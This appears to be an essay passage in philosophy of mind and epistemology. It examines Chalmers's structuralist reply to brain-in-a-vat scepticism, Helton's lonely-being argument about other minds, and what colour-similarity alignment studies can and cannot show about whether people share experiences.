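Most philosophers who resist the argument, including Descartes and Russell, try to show that Ben can know he isn't in a vat. In *Structuralism as a Response to Skepticism* (2018), Chalmers grants the sceptic that Ben can't know this, but denies that it follows that Ben can't know he has hands. It would follow only if a brain in a vat had no hands. He argues that if Ben has spent his whole life in a vat, the things he has always called his hands exist, and he is right to believe in them.

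Earlier philosophers had come close to this. O. K. Bouwsma argued in 1949 that a demon who makes flowers out of paper deceives people, because they could discover the trick, but that a demon whose flowers pass every possible test deceives nobody. Chalmers answers that we understand what an undiscoverable illusion would be. Hilary Putnam suggested in 1981 that when a lifelong brain in a vat thinks "tree", it may refer to the part of the program that causes its tree experiences. Chalmers replies that a word doesn't always refer to whatever causes people to use it. The loss of oxygen may have led chemists to talk about phlogiston, but "phlogiston" didn't refer to the loss of oxygen, or to anything else.

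### Replacing a name with a role

Chalmers relies on structuralism, here the view that claims about the physical world are claims about structure. Russell thought we learn from physics only how things are related. Chalmers extends this to ordinary beliefs about hands and tables, using a method he traces to Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis.

Things with more mass are harder to accelerate, attract one another more strongly and feel heavier to lift. According to structuralism, "mass" only means the property that plays this role, so nothing is lost if we instead say that there is *some property* such that all this is true of things with more of it. The same method works for charge, distance and duration, and leaves only the words of logic and mathematics, a few general ones such as "cause" and "law", and words for experiences.

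A structural description still needs its general words, because a purely logical and mathematical description has almost no content, as Carnap and the mathematician Max Newman noticed in the 1920s. For example, the claim that some relation puts ten things in a row is true of any ten things, because we can always list them in some order and count that order as the relation. So Chalmers requires the properties and relations to be reasonably natural and connected by causes and laws.

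His argument then has two premises:

1. Every claim about the physical world is equivalent to a claim about structure.
2. If a claim about what structure there is holds in an ordinary world, it also holds in a simulation that copies that world in full.

It follows that if "there is a table within reach" is true in the ordinary world, it is true in the simulation too. To see why the second premise is plausible, suppose that a computer feeds Ben his experiences by simulating everything around him. The computer has a data structure for the table and another for his hand. Each includes a number that plays the role of mass, because the program uses it to calculate how fast the object moves when pushed and how heavy it feels. The computer therefore contains things that stand in the relations that physics describes. If a demon produces Ben's experiences instead, it has to keep track of the same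 objects and relations in its mind, and the table is then a real thing made of the demon's thoughts.

In a simulation, mass is less basic than in an ordinary world, the programmer could suspend the laws, and all causes work through a processor. Chalmers replies that physicists could discover similar things about an ordinary world. They might find that mass derives from something deeper, that gravity works differently in other regions, or that a god brings about every effect. Nobody would then conclude that nothing has mass, so the meaning of "mass" doesn't rule out any of these possibilities.

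The Empire State Building is a harder example. Chalmers gives its mass as 331 million kilograms, but if engineers simulate it perfectly on a circuit weighing a few grams, nothing in the circuit has that mass. He answers that "mass" refers to whatever plays the role of mass *for us*. For someone living in an ordinary world, the engineers' building has only virtual mass. If that person has always lived in a simulation, a computational property plays the role for them, and the building they visit has the full 331 million kilograms.

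### What the reply leaves out

Some versions of the vat story include no copy of a world. If random electrical noise happened to give Ben a lifetime of orderly experiences, his beliefs about tables would be false. Chalmers accepts this, but he rules the story out by inference to the best explanation. That is much easier than ruling out a well-designed simulation, because the noise hypothesis explains nothing.

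He also accepts that some scenarios make particular beliefs false. If the computer simulates only the solar system in detail, Ben is right about his desk and wrong about distant galaxies. If scientists put his brain in a vat last night, he is still right that Paris is in France, but may be wrong that there is a table in front of him now. So the reply answers only the doubt that Ben might be wrong about nearly everything at once, and he could still be wrong about this particular table.

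Jonathan Vogel rejects structuralism because one side of a triangle must be shorter than the other two together, whereas numbers with the same causes and effects as distances could break that rule. If he is right, playing the role of distance isn't enough to be distance, and a brain in a vat doesn't have hands at any distance from anything. He had much the same reason for thinking that a computer's files would need extra rules.

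Chalmers regards space as the hardest case for his view. He allows that we may have an intuitive idea of space that goes beyond any role space plays, just as we seem to have an idea of redness as a simple quality spread over an apple. Physicists find only complicated properties in the apple's skin, and we still call apples red. Relativity theory implies that lengths depend on a frame of reference, and some physicists suspect that space isn't basic, but some people are still six feet tall. Ordinary claims about shape and size therefore don't require the space of intuition. If they did, they would probably be false even if we weren't brains in vats.

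His examples work well against the idea that space must be fundamental, but less well against Vogel's point about necessity, because relativity provides no example of a triangle that breaks the rule. Chalmers could still say that people would go on talking about distances if the rule turned out to be only a law of nature. That is probably true, though nobody has had to decide whether to keep talking that way.

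The dispute also affects the comparison with other minds. If Vogel is right, Ben's beliefs in the table and in Anna's pain both concern more than structure. The vat story would then threaten his belief in the table much as the zombie story threatens his belief in Anna's pain.

### Why the reply doesn't extend to Anna

Chalmers excludes other minds from his reply to the sceptic. A simulation built around Ben might give Anna a body and a wince but no experiences. To rule this out, Chalmers would have to assume that the right functional organisation guarantees experience. He thinks it would be odd to assume this in such a reply, and he doesn't need the assumption to defend our knowledge of tables. Even if everyone else were a zombie, he writes, there could still be a square object in front of him.

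Ben's belief that there is a table leaves open whether atoms or data fill the table's role, but his belief that Anna is in pain requires that whatever fills the role hurts. In the zombie story, Anna has the whole structure but no pain. So a structuralist can accept the vat story and still believe in tables, but he can't accept the zombie story and still believe that Anna is in pain.

### Stoljar's charge of inconsistency

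Stoljar (2020), in *Chalmers v Chalmers*, argued that Chalmers can't consistently hold both his structuralism and his dualism, the view that experience is something over and above the physical. Chalmers, in *Spatiotemporal Functionalism v. The Conceivability of Zombies*, reduces the difficulty to two claims:

- No physical truth guarantees, by reasoning alone, any truth about experience. This is why a world of zombies seems conceivable.
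- "The table is square" means that the table has the property that normally causes experiences of squareness.

If the claim about "square" is correct, anyone who knows that the table is square can deduce that somebody has experiences. But then a physical truth does guarantee a truth about experience.

Chalmers gives several answers. One is that he can argue for dualism from a single experience that the physical truths leave open, such as a dog's experience of a smell, which isn't needed to explain the word "square". Another is that he never thought space was only what causes spatial experiences. He thinks it is also what objects move through continuously, and that objects usually affect nearby things more than distant ones. In a world of zombies, something would still play those parts of space's role, and he thinks that would be enough for it to count as space.

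Chalmers's main answer is to distinguish everyday concepts of space and mass, which depend partly on how things look and feel, from the concepts of theoretical physics, which don't. The external-world sceptic doubts everyday beliefs, so the reply uses everyday concepts. The zombie argument is about whether what physics describes is all there is, so it uses the concepts of physics. Chalmers concludes that the fundamental gap lies between truths about structure and truths about experience.

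Stoljar instead recommended rejecting both dualism and structuralism in favour of a materialism on which physical truths guarantee truths about experience, although we don't yet know enough to see how. If he is right, the zombie story is incoherent. But Ben can't rely on this, since on Stoljar's view nobody can yet see the incoherence.

Chalmers's answer leaves open whose experiences help to fix the meaning of "square". He mentions one's own, those of one's community and those of one's species. If the meaning depends on a community's experiences, then "the table is square" implies that other people have experiences, and Ben can't know the table's shape without knowing that there are other minds. If it depends only on Ben's own experiences, he can know the table's shape without knowing anything about Anna. The reply to the external-world sceptic therefore works better with Ben's own experiences,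 but then it gives him no knowledge of Anna's.

### The lonely being

Someone might think that a reply which saves tables, trains and mountains has saved nearly everything. Helton argued in 2021 that it hasn't. She starts from her story of a person in a normal physical environment who, without knowing it, lives among mindless holograms. Applied to Ben, her argument is:

1. If Ben doesn't know that he isn't in this situation, he doesn't know that there are other minds.
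2. He doesn't know that he isn't in it.
3. So he doesn't know that there are other minds.

The first premise relies on closure, the principle Dretske rejected. Helton supports it with everyday cases. For example, if you know you parked on Morris Street, you can know on that basis that you didn't park on Witherspoon Street.

Helton claims only that the easy challenges to the second premise fail. A behaviourist will say that holograms that act like people have minds, but few philosophers now accept behaviourism. Someone else may suggest that Ben study neuroscience and compare Anna's brain with his own. Helton replies that whoever designed the holograms could give them convincing images of brains too.

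The most popular challenge is that the best explanation of why other people seem to have minds is that they do. Helton answers by comparing her story with the simulation hypothesis. Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that future civilisations may run so many simulations of people like us that we should take seriously the possibility that we live in one. Helton thinks that if this is a live possibility, so is a simulation with only one conscious inhabitant. If the builders cared about human welfare, they would hesitate to create billions of people who suffer from disease and disaster, but they might accept the suffering of one person for the sake of research, as scientists do with laboratory animals. For the same reasons, they might surround the last living human with holograms to study him in a natural setting.

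This shows that the ordinary explanation has a rival worth discussing, but not that the rival is nearly as good. Her builders need extraordinary technology, an interest in one person's social life, and scruples that forbid creating a crowd but permit deceiving Ben for a lifetime. Huemer's argument that every added detail lowers a hypothesis's probability applies here, as it does to the vat, but not to the zombie story, which adds no machinery. The best reply to the zombie story is that a law connecting brains with pain should hold for Anna's brain as well as Ben's. That reply doesn't work against holograms, which have no brains, so Ben needs both replies.

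### What goes when other minds go

Helton describes three groups of beliefs that would be false if Ben lived among holograms. The most obvious are beliefs about what others think and feel, such as that a friend is glad to see him or that commentators were surprised by the Brexit vote.

Some beliefs about what people *do* are also true only if those people have certain mental states. Suppose a squirrel runs after a jogger who hasn't noticed it. The jogger is moving away from the squirrel but not fleeing from it, because fleeing requires an intention to evade. Likewise, someone who holds up a placard without knowing there is a slogan on the back isn't protesting. So if Ben believes that a hologram is chasing a bus, he is right that it is moving after the bus but wrong that it is chasing it. Beliefs that holograms are refugees, artists or judges would be false for the same reason.

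The third group concerns institutions. If a country exists only because people recognise it, then "Botswana is a country" is false in a world of holograms. Helton presents this as more controversial, since some philosophers think that institutions depend only on how people behave.

She justifies calling this loss external-world scepticism by noting that epistemologists count being in a vat for only five seconds as a sceptical case, even though the person still knows a great deal about the past. Losing a great many beliefs of many different sorts is therefore enough for scepticism. She adds that the beliefs must matter. A demon who deceived Ben only about how many commas were in a sentence could spoil many of his beliefs without raising a problem that any philosopher would worry about.

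Helton admits that her threshold is vague and that the conclusion holds only for creatures who think about one another as much as humans do. Someone who thought only about rocks and stars would lose very little. The extent of Ben's loss therefore depends on what he thinks about, and does not affect how strong his evidence is that Anna has a mind.

### Why functionalism doesn't close the gap

A functionalist seems able to extend Chalmers's reply to minds. For a functionalist, "pain" works like "mass", so a simulated Anna is in pain if something in her plays the role of pain. Helton (2023), in *On being a lonely brain-in-a-vat*, argues that this extension fails.

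She borrows a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in 1981. It holds a conversation by looking up what has been said so far in an enormous table and printing the reply stored there. Block thought that such a machine would behave as though it were intelligent and have the intelligence of a toaster. In Helton's story, Ben is a brain in a vat whose makers died out long ago, and everyone he meets is a program of this sort. She argues as follows:

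1. If "feels joy" works as structuralists say "is a train" works, it applies to these programs, because they do everything that an observer could see a joyful friend do.
2. "Feels joy" doesn't apply to them.
3. So "feels joy" doesn't work in that way.

A functionalist can agree that the programs feel nothing. On her view the role of joy includes its effects on other mental states, such as making worries fade, and a look-up table has no worries. But she is then relying on facts about what goes on inside Anna, and Ben would have the same evidence if none of it went on. Helton concludes that functionalism explains what the programs lack but does not help Ben find out whether he is surrounded by them.

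She also compares our reactions to surprising discoveries. If the stuff in lakes turned out not to be H₂O, we would conclude that water was something else. If a train turned out to run on a look-up table, it isn't clear that we would stop calling it a train. But if we found out that our friends were look-up tables, we would be shocked and conclude that they had never felt joy.

The contrast comes partly from how Helton uses the word "structure". In her version, a structuralist appeals only to what an observer could detect from outside, or to whatever lies behind it. Chalmers also counts the causal structure of particles that nobody sees. If a computer simulates Anna's brain in detail, a functionalist can say that the simulation's structure includes her joy. The look-up table resembles Chalmers's example of a simulation that copies only large objects, in which there are tables but perhaps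 no atoms. For a functionalist, then, Anna's joy is more like the atoms in a table than like the table itself. Ben has to infer the joy and the atoms from what they do, and he can be wrong about both while being right about the table.

He also has some reason to dismiss the look-up table. Twenty words from a vocabulary of ten thousand can be strung together in 10⁸⁰ ways, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most of these strings are nonsense, but a long conversation runs to thousands of words, so the table would still be enormous. Any builder would prefer a program that works out its replies. Helton points out, though, that her argument doesn't require look-up tables. Any program that behaves like a person but has the wrong inner organisation would do, and some of these might be small enough to build.

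Helton suggests that external-world scepticism may be two problems, one about things like tables and quarks and the other about minds and whatever depends on them, and that each may need its own solution. She thinks this could be so even if minds are entirely natural. Her argument establishes this split only for people who answer the external-world sceptic in Chalmers's way. As she noted in 2021, someone who rejects closure can use the same reply against both sceptics. Someone who relies on inference to the best explanation can too, although the premises will differ.

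### Matching colours without their names

Structure may still reveal something about another person's experience, because experiences have a structure of their own. Red looks more like orange than like green, whatever each colour is like to see. In a thought experiment that goes back to John Locke, one person sees tomatoes the way another sees grass, although both call tomatoes red. If Ben and Anna differ like that, their words won't reveal it, but comparing which colours each of them finds similar might.

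In an invented example, Ben rates how different three patches look to him: red and orange differ by 2, red and blue by 6, and orange and blue by 7. Anna rates three unlabelled patches. Her patches A and B differ by 6, B and C by 2, and A and C by 7. Only one way of matching her patches to his preserves all the distances. B and C must be red and orange, so A is blue. Since A is closer to B than to C, B must be red. If patch B was in fact the red one, Anna's experience of it has the same position among her experiences as Ben's has among his. The matching doesn't require assuming that they mean the same thing by "red". But if all three distances had been equal, every matching would have fitted equally well.

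Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues did this with 93 colours in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025). They recruited 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, and checked the colour-blind group with an online version of the standard test. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs. This was too few to work out the structure of one person's experience, so they pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. They placed the 93 colours as points in space, with similar colours close together, and had a computer search for the pairing of two groups' points that best preserved the distances. They checked the pairing against the colour labels only afterwards. They repeated the comparison with 20 random pairs of groups.

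| Groups compared | Right colour was the best match | Right colour was in the best three | Right colour was in the best five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical vision with typical vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical vision with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

The failure to match typical with colour-blind groups is informative because an ordinary comparison would have made them look quite similar. In the researchers' worked example, their ratings had a correlation of 0.66. But colour-blind people's reds and greens lay close together, which was probably enough to make the matching fail.

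### What a match leaves open

Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose structures differ must have different experiences, but they say that having matching structures does not guarantee having the same experiences. Their method is therefore better at detecting differences between people's experiences than at showing that they are the same.

Even the sameness of structure has been shown only for groups. A few people with unusual colour experience could be hidden among 128 others, and the researchers estimate that to test individuals they would need more than 4,000 judgements from each person. They also warn that people's judgements may reflect their knowledge of colours as well as how the colours look.

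Jenny Bosten and Anna Franklin, who study colour vision, doubt that similarity judgements reveal anything specific about experience. They were responding to a related experiment by Yusuke Moriguchi and colleagues, reported in Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025), which compared the similarity judgements of children and adults. Moriguchi's team concluded that children's colour experience is structured similarly to adults', with subtle changes as they grow up. In *Do color similarity judgments vary with age* (2025), Bosten and Franklin took adults' answers, replaced some with random ones (20 per cent for a simulated three-year-old, 5 per cent for a twelve-year-old) and made the rest less precise. This reproduced the supposed changes. They add that models of the basic colour signals in the visual system predict similarity judgements well, so a difference in people's judgements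 could come from any stage between the eye and the cortex.

Zombies make this objection more serious. A zombie's eyes and brain would process colour signals exactly as Anna's do, so it would give the same ratings and match Ben just as well. Machines already provide something like an actual case. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, compared people's colour judgements with those of large language models, and found that the method could match the structure of the models' judgements with that of people with typical vision. The researchers don't conclude that the models see colours. The philosopher Keith Allen, in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, makes the same point against the claim that the human results show we all see the same colours.

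Allen also argues that matching structures don't rule out Locke's case. If Anna's red differs from Ben's, all her other colours may differ too, so that the relations between them stay the same. If the structure is lopsided, as in the example with three patches, no reshuffling of Ben's own colours would preserve every distance. Anna could still differ from him if her colours had qualities that Ben has never experienced but that form the same pattern. The matching rates suggest that the structure is fairly lopsided, since a computer wouldn't keep finding the right pairing if many others fitted equally well. They are much stronger evidence against large-scale swaps than against small shifts between neighbouring shades, because the best match was exactly right only about half the time.

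Some researchers think that experiences whose relations match do not differ in any other way. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* (2026) identifies the redness of red with its position among other colour experiences, such as being more like orange than like blue. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* (2026) adds a stricter test, which counts two people's qualia structures as equivalent only if the whole structures align. If an experience is nothing more than its position, Ben could in principle learn what red is like for Anna from enough of her judgements, and Russell was wrong to think that knowledge of structure leaves out quality.

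But someone born without colour vision could learn all of those relations and still, it seems, not know what red looks like. Ben knows because he has seen it. When he supposes that the quality in Anna's red position is like the one in his, he relies on the similarity of their eyes and brains, and on his own experience to know what that quality is. The colour experiments make this inference more precise by ruling out differences that would have shown up in her judgements. He still needs the inference, though, and the experiments can't establish whether she has any experience at all, because the researchers assumed that the people giving the ratings were conscious.
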